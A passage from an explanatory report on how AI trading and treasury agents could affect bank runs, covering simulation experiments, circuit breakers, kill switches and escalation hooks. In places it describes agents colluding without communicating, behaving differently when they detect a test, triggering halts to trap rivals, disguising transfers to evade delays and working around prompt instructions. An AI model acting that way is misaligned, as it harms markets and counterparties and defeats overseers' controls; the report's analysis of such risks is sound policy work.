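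Brunnermeier also suggests designing the AI to treat its stated objective as only partial evidence of what people want. Suppose an agent is about to withdraw its firm's money and an official objects. An agent that treats its objective as complete has no reason to stop, but for one designed this way, the objection may be a sign that it has missed something. He would have the AI infer the preferences of the regulator and the central bank from their behavior, so that it would take a request from either into account.

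But the bank pays for the agent to serve the bank. In the earlier example of an insolvent firm, a lender near the front of the queue lost 3 by agreeing to wait. A model that gave weight to the regulator's wishes would need a rule for how much of the bank's money to give up. A bank might reasonably refuse to use a model if officials and a supplier had set that rule between themselves.

Retraining would do little during a crisis, because training and testing a model takes far longer than a bank run. Suppliers could cut off access faster, but that would also stop the agents' useful work. Bank supervisors also have less standing with an AI company than with a bank, especially if the company is foreign. The supplier does not own the money, so it cannot promise to leave it where it is.

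Even a supplier willing to help officials could not reach every firm. Danielsson explains that firms can download open-weight models, which are only months behind the best, and run them on their own computers. The developer cannot alter a copy that a bank already runs. A bank that disliked a supplier's arrangement with officials could switch to an open-weight model without losing much capability.

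A supplier planning its next model has time to check that an official request is genuine. In a crisis it would have less time, and a forged or mistaken instruction could affect all its customers at once. That would be worse than a forged message to a single firm, because other firms might still notice that firm's error.

### Separate announcements for people and machines

If agents and people interpret official language differently, a central bank could address them separately. Brunnermeier discusses holding two press conferences. One would give people a narrative to steady their expectations, and the other would give machines training data.

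He thinks this would help only partly. Agents differ in sophistication, so one version might not suit them all. A statement that makes a central bank credible to people may also show a capable agent how to exploit the bank. Suppose the central bank promises to buy a bond whenever its price falls below 90. This tells savers they have some protection, but it also tells an agent exactly how far it must push the price before the central bank has to pay. Investors with the best AI would also keep their advantage over everyone else.

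Agents could also read the version meant for people. They would compare it with the version meant for them, and any difference in emphasis could become a reason to trade, which is the danger SEACEN describes. Training data also takes effect slowly, since it influences only models trained later. In a run, an agent would need a message it could use immediately.

A central bank could reduce both problems by publishing the same commitment as a prose explanation for people and as signed data for agents. The data would state the amount of lending on offer, the conditions and the end date, and would be quick to read and hard to forge. But officials have sometimes wanted firms to think that help was possible without promising it, a practice known as constructive ambiguity, and they would struggle to express that in a data field that requires an amount.

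## Do AI agents run together or hold steady in experiments?

Whether an agent stays or leaves depends largely on what it expects other agents to do. Researchers have begun to study this by putting groups of agents into small artificial markets, and the results vary sharply with the kind of agent, the model and the rules of the experiment.

### Thirty investors in a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), gave the same choice to two kinds of AI agent. Fifty investors each hold one share in a mutual fund. Twenty of them never sell. The other thirty are AI agents, which choose at the same moment whether to redeem their share for 1 or stay. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, so every redemption leaves less for those who stay. An investor who stays receives:

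2s × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here W is the number of investors who redeem, and s is the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever the others do, an investor should redeem if s is below 0.5 and stay if it is above 0.77. Between those values, the right choice depends on how many others redeem. At 0.55, for example, staying pays better if no more than 13 of the other 29 agents redeem.

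The first kind of agent used Q-learning, in which a program tries each action many times and keeps a running score of the rewards from each. These agents played 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole training 25 times. The second kind was a language model, DeepSeek R1, which read a description of the game and reasoned about it before answering. The researchers queried it separately for each of the thirty investors and ran the game three times.

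The Q-learning agents and the language models both behaved sensibly when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong. In the middle range, all thirty Q-learning agents redeemed when s was below about 0.56, and all stayed when it was above. The language models split, even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions. Some stayed because they predicted that the others would settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they predicted caution, assumed the rest were equally likely to stay or redeem, or guarded against the worst case.

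The models calculated the tipping point fairly accurately. In one version of the game, when s was 0.55, their written reasoning put it at 13.6 redemptions on average, close to the correct figure of 13.3. They disagreed only about what the others would do. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared focal point, something each model could expect the others to act on. An official's public request to stay could be such a focal point, but the researchers did not include one.

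In another version of the experiment, each agent received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of s rather than the true figure. The language models then all reasoned in the same way, expecting the others to redeem if their estimates fell below some cut-off. When s was 0.55 and estimates could be wrong by up to 0.05, 16 agents redeemed and 14 stayed, because they had received different estimates. The private estimates made the group more predictable but did not prevent the run. By the paper's formula, the cut-off is about 0.57, so some agents still left a fund that was worth staying in.

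The Q-learning agents did much worse once the fund could default. In this version, investors who stay get nothing if the fund defaults and more if it doesn't, so their average payoff is the same as before. The Q-learning agents redeemed together even when s was around 0.8, where staying is the better choice whatever the others do. The language models hardly changed their behaviour.

The scoring method explains why. After each round, the new score for an action is nine-tenths of the old score plus one-tenth of the latest payoff. Suppose s is 0.8 and staying has a score of 1.6, while redeeming always scores 1. Five defaults in a row would reduce the score for staying to 0.94. The agent would then start to redeem, and because it would seldom stay, it would have little chance to learn that staying pays better. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself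 once and afterwards avoided cold stoves too.

An official could not have persuaded these agents not to redeem, because they observe only the strength of the fund. Smaller losses did make them less prone to redeem. When investors recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the fund strength at which the agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. But the agents learned this over many rounds of training, so a guarantee that an authority announced on the day of a crisis would probably come too late to change their behavior.

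### Copying other traders, and colluding with them

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models follow the crowd. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. All four are now well behind the best models.

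Eight traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint about the value that is right 70 per cent of the time. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 if the first trader buys. If the second trader's hint then points to 0, it cancels out the first trader's hint, which presumably pointed to 100, and the asset's expected value is 50. The second trader should therefore sell at 70 rather than copy the first. In another version, the price adjusts more slowly and copying can sometimes be profitable.

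| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private hint | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that ignored the hint and went with or against the crowd | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models did ignore their hints and trade, they tended to go against the crowd.

A firm would probably tell its agent to maximise profit, so Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which they told the models when copying would be profitable. The models then copied more often. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), they still passed up most of the profitable chances to copy, and they also ignored their hints more often when doing so was unprofitable. Colours also affected the results. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the models gave very few sensible answers.

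The result is reassuring about bubbles but is weaker evidence about runs. A trader in this game earns the difference between the price and the asset's true value, and later traders can't change that value. In a run, what others do later can change the asset's value, so even an agent with no tendency to imitate might join one.

Some programs also learn to act together for profit. Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs that learned by trial and error coordinated their trades without communicating and earned more than they would have by competing. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary of the ECB study, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) contrast this with their own Q-learning investors, which also ended up acting in unison but all lost by it. In neither case did the programs make an agreement that an official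 could discover or renegotiate.

Experiments with larger simulated markets suggest that an agent's instructions strongly affect how it trades. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that language models consistently kept to the trading strategies they were given. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) studied a market made up entirely of AI traders and found that their trades followed their stated expectations more closely than people's do. Changing their prompts could steady the market, so the paper suggests that regulators might require "cognitive guardrails" in prompts. *Machine Spirits* (2026) is more pessimistic and concludes that it is hard to know whether a market with such agents will produce a bubble.

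### Runs on simulated banks and borrowers

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026) reports the experiment closest to the ten lenders. It tested seven recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four Chinese models from the GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. All the agents in a game used the same model, and each model played every version of every game five times.

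In the first game, fifteen depositors decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw. If the bank survives, a depositor who stays to the end gets 1.114 for each unit deposited. The bank has little cash and must sell its assets at 0.85 to pay those who leave. It fails once depositors have withdrawn about 57 per cent of deposits. In the second game, eight creditors have lent to a firm, and their loans fall due in pairs. On the game's figures, the firm can survive if one of the first two creditors demands repayment but is just insolvent if both do, much like the firm with ten lenders.

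When the agents could not communicate, they usually brought down a bank or firm that could have paid them all. Fu and colleagues then let them make promises in three ways: the bank or firm could pay agents that promised to stay, it could ask for the promise without paying, or the depositors or creditors could form their own coalition.

| What the agents could do | Bank survived | Firm paid every creditor |
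|---|---|---|
| Make no promises | 8 of 35 games | 6 of 35 |
| Accept payment for a promise to stay | 19 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Sign an unpaid agreement at the bank's or firm's request | 25 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Form a coalition of depositors or creditors | 26 of 35 | 20 of 35 |

In the third row, a request without payment roughly tripled the number of survivals, which is encouraging for persuasion. In the creditors' game this agreement is a standstill, as in the London Approach, except that the troubled firm makes the request. Paying for promises worked less well, partly because the payments added to the debts of a bank or firm that was already weak. The public money that accompanied requests in Korea and Vienna did not come from the borrower, so this result is not evidence against it.

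Promises helped most when agents made them early. In bank games that allowed promises, the bank survived 58 per cent of the time when less than a fifth of depositors' money was committed in the first three rounds, and 91 per cent when more than four-fifths was. Agents that had made no promise also responded to others' promises. One Claude depositor cited the total already committed as a sign of stability and put its own chance of withdrawing at 5 per cent. This fits the earlier reasoning that a self-interested agent will wait if it has good evidence that enough others will, though models less inclined to withdraw may also have been more likely to promise.

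Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With unpaid agreements or coalitions available, groups of the two OpenAI models survived only 6 of 40 bank and creditor games, while the other five models survived 87 of 100. DeepSeek's depositors never caused the bank to fail, even without promises, but its creditors always caused the firm to fail unless they could form a coalition. An official who knew only that a market was full of AI agents could not have predicted these results.

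Fu and colleagues also tested requests that require firms to act together. Fifteen backers could each pledge one unit to a project that needed fourteen. The project went ahead in 27 of 35 games without any agreement and in 30 of 35 when the founder could ask for letters of intent. The letters mainly saved time, with successful projects starting after an average of 1.8 rounds instead of 3.4.

The failure rates are less trustworthy than the differences between rows. The researchers deliberately set the games near the point where they could go either way, and the depositors' instructions included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk. Each agent also reported a chance of leaving, and the computer then drew the outcome, so small doubts could add up. If every depositor had reported only a 7 per cent chance in each round, about 58 per cent of them would have left after twelve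 rounds, enough to break the bank. The agents in fact became much more alarmed than that when no promises were possible, and their reported chances rose towards 53 per cent.

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, recreated the events of March 2023 with a smaller and older model, GPT-4.1-mini. Their simulated depositors each belonged to one of three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, and could read one another's posts on a social network. About 81 per cent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 35 per cent of insured ones. The simulated First Republic lost 40 per cent of its deposits and failed, while the regional bank lost 6 per cent and survived. Runs were more likely and faster when depositors were more connected.

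The order of the failures was partly built in, because Rajan and Ruaño gave each bank a different starting risk and a different level of withdrawals at which it would fail. They also used the language model to imitate human depositors, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents that manage money for their owners. They checked the model against a laboratory experiment with people. Like the people, it moved towards the safer bank as the danger grew, but its choices varied less.

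### Has anyone tested an official's request?

None of these experiments on redemptions, herding and bank runs included an official who made an announcement or asked the agents to wait. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether AI agents would respond to persuasion by an authority, which is the evidence most needed on this subject.

Rajan and Ruaño's scenario includes the support that large banks gave First Republic with officials' encouragement. The simulation adds this support as extra cash and a lower risk of default at a fixed moment, so the result cannot show what a request from officials would have added.

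The unpaid agreements in Fu and colleagues' games are a better guide to how agents would respond to an official's request. Once an agent signed, it had to give a round's notice before leaving, and the information it received about other signatories was certified as true. An official can seldom offer either assurance, so the games may overstate what a request would achieve. But the request in the games came from the bank or firm in trouble, which had an obvious interest in the answer, and agents might find an authority with no money at stake easier to believe. The agreements also gave agents newer information than they would otherwise have had, and the researchers did not separate the effect of this information from that of the promise.

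### What central banks are trying

Central banks have started to build their own simulations. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank on a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will compare these agents with programs that follow fixed rules and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project had published no results as of BIS's last update in June.

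*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank of England told Parliament its testing would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off. BIS's outline of *Project Logos* also plans to explore interventions to shape the agents' behaviour. These could include a message from a simulated central bank, which would provide the missing experiment.

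The nearest equivalent with human firms is the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario of 2023–24. Breeden describes this kind of work as a stress simulation with several rounds, focused on how market participants behave as they learn of each other's actions. In an ordinary stress test, each firm separately reports what it would do if prices fell. Two funds might each plan to sell bonds to the other, and neither would discover the conflict. A further round lets them find out and change their plans, much as the New York Fed's calls in 1997 let banks learn what others were doing about Korea.

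Breeden argues that AI makes such exercises more important and should change how central banks run them. Firms could, for instance, submit the answers of the agents they actually use. Officials could then make a request between two rounds and see which answers changed. People in an exercise know that no money is at risk and may give supervisors the answers they think supervisors want. Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test, so neither people's answers nor agents' answers would show for certain how firms would act in a real crisis.

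### From a small game to a real market

In an artificial market, researchers can change one thing at a time, which they cannot do in a real crisis. They can show that a run is possible even when nobody has told an agent to cause one, and that a particular kind of promise makes a run less likely, but they cannot show how often real agents would run. Brunnermeier warns that results from simulated agents may change with the model version, the prompt, the tools or the policy in force, and he recommends using such simulations to explore scenarios and design stress tests.

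In the ECB study, fewer of the language models redeemed when the researchers described the same game without mentioning a fund or money. The researchers suspect that financial language makes the models more cautious. The agents' written reasons should also be read with caution, because Brunnermeier points out that an explanation is another output of the model and may not describe what produced the decision.

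Real markets would also contain a mix of models, whereas each game in the ECB and Fu experiments used copies of a single model. A mix might make the Q-learning agents' behaviour less uniform, or it might make it harder for any agent to predict the others' actions.

The largest omission from the experiments is a firm that owns the agent. The simulated depositors and creditors had no treasurer whom an official could telephone, no supervisor to answer to and no business to protect after the last round. A real firm has all three, so the experiments show only what agents may do in the minutes before anyone at the firm steps in.

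## Can a mandated pause give people time to confer?

After the 1987 crash, the exchanges' overnight close gave the New York Fed time to call the banks. A mandated pause is a rule that deliberately creates such a gap by stopping or slowing activity for a set time once a trigger is met. The most familiar kind is the circuit breaker in share trading.

### How circuit breakers work

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988. The current version, in place since 2013, measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

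| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3.25 p.m. | From 3.25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Each of the two lower triggers can stop trading only once a day. The halt applies to every American share exchange at the same time, and the futures exchanges also stop trading contracts on the index.

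A second rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual shares. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's shares the band is usually 5 per cent either way, so if the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share stops trading in it for five minutes, and the other exchanges must stop too. European exchanges rely mainly on halts in individual securities and have no equivalent of the American index trigger.

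### Five seconds in May 2010

The American rule for single shares is a response to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the American futures regulator, reconstructs what happened next.

At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the market. Its program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this time it took about 20 minutes.

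High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the company's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. The value of waiting buy orders had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

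At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff were deciding whether to resume trading. For some shares the only orders left were placeholders at absurd prices, so a few trades went through at a cent and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m. The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered because the Dow Jones index fell by only about 9 per cent, and under the rule then in force only a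 20 per cent fall could stop trading after 2.30 p.m.

The five-second halt was too short for people to confer. It seems to have worked by interrupting programs that were responding to one another, which gave other programs time to post new buy orders. The halt probably helped, because the recovery began so soon after it, while the original seller was still selling. But this is only one event, and the buyers might have come back anyway. Economists also still disagree about what caused the crash, partly because American prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with placing large orders that day that he meant to cancel.

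### Rushing to sell before the halt

The prospect of a halt can also make a fall worse. Suppose a fund has to raise $50 million by evening to pay customers who are leaving. If the market is down 6.5 per cent and trading will halt at 7, the fund has good reason to sell immediately, and its sale brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example is from China. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in an index of large Chinese shares stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended trading for the day. The index hit both triggers on the first day, the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, the second less than three minutes after trading resumed, and trading lasted less than 15 minutes in total that day. The regulator suspended the rule that night and said it had done more harm than good.

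The Chinese triggers were only two percentage points apart, and the second one stopped trading until the next day, so anyone who needed to sell had a few minutes at most. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the sell-off.

In theory, a mandated trading halt can make prices more volatile before it begins. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which can make prices more variable and the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, found a similar effect in a model where some investors borrow to buy shares. These investors can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they cut their borrowing as the trigger approaches,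 and prices become more volatile.

Studies of real markets disagree:

- **United States, 1997.** On 27 October the Dow fell by 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the index took only 24 minutes to fall to the next trigger, at 550 points. Some traders told the SEC's staff that they had hurried to sell before the second halt.
- **Taiwan.** Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied shares that could move by no more than 7 per cent a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower one, which matters more in a panic.
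- **Nasdaq after 2010.** *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses in single shares interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price. However, prices were more volatile after a pause, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

The American market-wide rule had its first real use in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It stopped trading four times, always at the 7 per cent trigger.

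| Date in March 2020 | When the halt began | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9.34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9.35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| Monday 16 | One second after the 9.30 a.m. opening | 12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12.56 p.m. | 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, with no significant magnet effect. However, the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell before the halt. Even so, the market never reached the 13 per cent trigger. A wide gap between triggers appears to help, because sellers who miss the first halt still have room to trade before the next.

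AI agents might make the magnet effect stronger. Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have been useful in flash crashes, but warns that a capable agent would exploit them. It might set off a halt to trap its rivals, or take a position that will profit when trading resumes. Suppose an agent has already sold its shares and the market is down 6.8 per cent. A small further sale would stop trading before slower firms could get out, and the agent could then buy from any that were desperate for cash at the reopening. Brunnermeier cites no case of this happening. Exchanges could make such manipulation harder by choosing the exact trigger at random within a published range, though nervous traders might then start selling at the top of the range.

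### What people did with the time

In 15 minutes, people at a trading firm can check whether a price is an error, find cash for a margin call and decide whether to buy, but they have little time to bargain with other firms. If one official makes ten calls of ten minutes each, the last firm waits an hour and a half for its call. The rescue of LTCM took about 23 hours from the Tuesday evening meeting to the agreement, and the officials had visited the fund before that meeting.

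The March 2020 trading halts were too short for persuasion, and officials did not try to use them for it. The Fed announced many of its largest measures while the share market was closed. It cut interest rates almost to zero on the evening of Sunday 15 March, and the next morning the market fell so fast that it triggered the circuit breaker within a second of opening.

Hong Kong tried a much longer pause in 1987, when its stock exchange closed on Tuesday 20 October and stayed shut for the rest of the week. The company that guaranteed trades in share-index futures could not have covered the losses it faced, and the government, banks and brokers used the closure to arrange HK$2 billion of support for it. Joint action of this kind takes officials days. But investors could not sell for four days while other markets were falling, and when the exchange reopened the following Monday, the main index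 fell by a third.

Halting an exchange also leaves people other ways to pull out their money. Lenders can still refuse to renew loans, depositors can still withdraw, and trading partners can still demand cash. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed automatic trading in many shares while rival exchanges continued at full speed, and some critics thought this sent sell orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers. Danielsson and Uthemann's concern that agents might avoid a halt by using another market is therefore plausible. A pause gives officials time only if it covers all the important ways to pull out money, and in a bank run the most important is withdrawing deposits.

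### Pauses on withdrawals

Before deposit insurance, closing the banks was a common response to a run. In February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks for eight days. Depositors elsewhere feared that their own states would do the same and hurried to withdraw their money, a magnet effect on a national scale. By 4 March nearly every state had closed or restricted its banks.

President Franklin Roosevelt took office that day, and early on Monday 6 March he closed every bank in the country. Congress passed an emergency banking law that Thursday. Officials began to sort sound banks from doubtful ones, and on Sunday 12 March Roosevelt explained on the radio that only sound banks would reopen. These banks reopened in stages from the next morning. By the end of the month, people had returned about two-thirds of the cash they had hoarded.

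*Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) attributes the recovery after the 1933 bank holiday mainly to the Emergency Banking Act, which allowed the Fed to supply as much currency as the reopened banks might need. Depositors treated this as a guarantee of their money. On this account, the week of closure mattered because it gave officials time to prepare that guarantee. The closure was also expensive for some customers, since roughly a third of the country's banks did not reopen that week and more than 2,000 never did.

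A more recent rule for American money market funds repeated Michigan's problem. These funds hold short-term debt, and many companies use them like bank accounts. From 2016, a fund could charge a fee or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days if less than 30 per cent of its assets could quickly be turned into cash. In March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds closer to this threshold, according to *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021). The rule was meant to prevent runs, but it gave investors a reason to withdraw before a fund reached the published threshold. In 2023 the SEC removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions.

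A bank could avoid this by promising to stop after a fixed number of withdrawals. In Diamond's example of a hundred depositors, 25 need their money early. If everyone knows that the bank will pay 25 people and then stop, the other 75 can be sure that enough will be left for them and have no reason to run. But if they panic anyway and all hundred join the queue in random order, only about six of the 25 who need the money will be paid, and the other 19 will get nothing that day.

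### What would it cost to delay agents' transfers?

Suppose a regulator required transfers ordered by AI agents to wait until the next morning once a bank had lost a set share of its deposits in an hour. In the earlier example from Danielsson and Uthemann's model, replacing half the investors with agents raised the resilience needed to avoid a run from 0.30 to 0.40. If the delay left agents no more likely than people to withdraw their money in time, the figure would return to 0.30.

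Most depositors would lose very little interest. On $1 million at 4 per cent a year, one day's interest is about $110. The serious harm would be to a company that needed the money that day, for example to pay wages. Greece faced a similar problem in 2015, when it closed its banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. People could still pay one another electronically within the country, so much everyday business continued. Allowing domestic payments works when the danger is money leaving the country, but in a run on one bank, the rule has to stop payments to other domestic banks. The regulator could exempt wages and bills, but an agent might then pay its owner's bills months early, or disguise a transfer to a related company as a bill payment.

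Uninsured depositors could lose far more if the bank turned out to be insolvent. Without the delay, their agents might have withdrawn all their money, but the delay would make them share the loss with everyone else. That may be fairer than rewarding the fastest, but depositors who understood the rule would tell their agents to withdraw earlier, at the first sign of a large outflow.

A delay for agents alone would also give an advantage to anyone who could make the transfer themselves by phone, and agents might simply alert their owners to do so. Banks would have to know which instructions came from agents, and they cannot always tell. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has found unresolved questions about liability and compensation when automated transactions go wrong, according to Business Quarter, and a wrongly delayed payment would raise the same questions. A short delay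 on all large transfers, whoever ordered them, would be easier to enforce but would inconvenience more customers.

Even a one-night pause would have helped during the run on SVB. A pause from Thursday afternoon to Monday morning would have let officials prepare Sunday's announcement without a disorderly Friday. But they would have used the time to decide on a guarantee rather than to persuade depositors.

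### The debate about kill switches

A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading for a fixed time because prices have moved, while a kill switch shuts off a particular system or class of systems until someone restores it. In June 2026 Breeden asked whether markets that use AI agents need similar guardrails, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse. She listed this as a subject for research, along with whether agents could have public policy objectives built into them.

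Press reports made the idea sound more settled and gave it different meanings. Financial Institutions News (2026) described the Bank of England as considering whether to make organisations build in kill switches, which would put the control inside each firm. In September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) attributed a similar demand to Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor. But in the remarks quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026), Bailey called more broadly for rigorous testing of the most advanced models, before and after release, to make sure that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thought a formal regulatory framework might come later but was not the place to start. In these remarks, he did not propose a market-wide switch for trading, which would be only one form of intervention.

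Critics doubt that anyone could safely use a market-wide switch. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority run an AI Consortium of experts from finance, technology and universities. Some members have warned that a switch could stop payments as well as trading, especially if the same models or suppliers serve both. Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, adds that financial firms depend on AI to function, so a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. Systems at many institutions would be interacting at the time, and some might anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it.

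Brunnermeier explains how the damage could spread. Programs supply most of the standing offers to buy and sell, so switching them off would leave human traders with far fewer trading partners. It would also break hedges, which are positions that offset risks elsewhere. Suppose a dealer has bought $100 million of shares from a pension fund, and its agent is about to sell $100 million of futures to cancel the risk. If the switch takes effect between the two trades and prices then fall by 5 per cent, the dealer loses $5 million that the hedge would have covered. Its lenders may then demand more cash when it can't easily sell anything to raise it.

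Something similar happened on a smaller scale on 24 August 2015. American shares opened sharply lower, and the rule for single shares halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a share). Firms normally keep a fund's price in line with its contents by buying one and selling the other, but they could not do this reliably while trading in either kept stopping. About a fifth of these funds fell by 20 per cent or more at some point that day, compared with about one in twenty company shares. The halts were not the only cause, but the episode supports Brunnermeier's point that stopping some trades can make others more dangerous.

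Another country might also control the switch. Financial Institutions News compares the idea to what it calls a regulatory kill switch, a recent American decision that cut Britain off from Anthropic's most advanced Claude models. A British bank that relied on those models for trading would have lost them when the American government chose, regardless of conditions in London's markets that day.

### A slower market for people

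Brunnermeier's remedy is to split the market in advance into a venue for fast trading dominated by AI and a slower one for simple orders. He compares this to the watertight compartments in a ship. If AI trading malfunctioned, people could still trade on the slow venue. The regulator could then use a kill switch on the fast venue with less fear, and could temporarily let essential business move to the slow one.

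The slow venue has to operate all the time, because people lose skills they don't use. Traders who had not set a price themselves for years would be of little help if the automated trading systems stopped. Brunnermeier compares this to cash. As people switch to digital payments, the network of cash machines and depots shrinks, and nobody can rebuild it quickly in an emergency. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, card payments failed and people could pay only with cash.

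Splitting buyers and sellers between two venues has a cost in normal times, as Brunnermeier acknowledges, because they have more trouble finding each other. If the gap between buying and selling prices were, for illustration, 0.02 per cent on the fast venue and 0.10 per cent on the slow one, someone who bought and later sold $10,000 of shares would pay $2 on the first and $10 on the second. Most investors would choose the cheaper venue, so regulators might have to require or subsidise some use of the slow one. Brunnermeier leaves to further research the question of how to divide the market without losing too much liquidity.

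Slower trading also has some benefits. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied how fast traders on the London Stock Exchange race to act on the same news. They estimated that a market design that eliminated these races would reduce trading costs by 17 per cent. One proposed design would match orders in batches many times a second instead of one by one. That would remove the advantage of being a few millionths of a second faster, but it would still be far too quick for people to confer. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Rösch) provides more direct evidence about people. When the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor in March 2020 because of the pandemic, shares that had relied on floor traders became more expensive to trade and less accurately priced, compared with shares that had none. So human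 traders can still be useful on an ordinary day, at least alongside machines.

Keeping the two venues apart is the harder problem. In 2010 the E-mini traded in Chicago and the shares traded mainly in and around New York, yet the fall spread between them within minutes because the same firms traded in both. A slow venue would need to limit such links and decide whether to admit a person who follows an AI adviser in every decision. Brunnermeier calls these half-human traders "centaurs", and excluding them might leave the venue with few members.

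The slow venue may also be too small. If it normally handled 5 per cent of all trading, and the regulator switched off the rest while everyone still wanted to trade, it would face twenty times its usual business. Its members might also not want to buy after watching the fast market collapse. The regulator could first pause both venues for a few hours, so that people could find out what had gone wrong and officials could ask large investors to return together.

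## Can an agent be made to stop and hand the decision to a person?

A mandated pause stops every firm in a market, including those that had no plan to leave. A firm could instead build an escalation hook into its own agent. This is a point at which the agent must stop and pass a decision to a named person because it is too large to leave to software. If the hook works, officials can once again call a person.

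### A hook after two minutes

Suppose a treasury agent manages a bank's $1 billion loan to a securities firm, which must repay any part of it on demand. At 10 a.m. the agent concludes that the borrower looks weak. It starts to withdraw $50 million a minute, and by 10.20 it has withdrawn the whole loan. Officials could not convene a meeting in that time, and the bank's treasurer might not know that the money was moving.

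If the hook is set at 10 per cent, the agent stops at 10.02 and calls the treasurer while $900 million is still in place. How much this helps depends on details the bank has to settle beforehand.

The limit that triggers a stop should apply to the total the bank has withdrawn from that borrower during the day, through any agent or account. If it applied to each withdrawal separately, the agent could stay under it by making many small ones. Knight Capital's limit did not work because nothing enforced it. Here the payment system should enforce the limit, because an agent might misread or work around an instruction in its own prompt.

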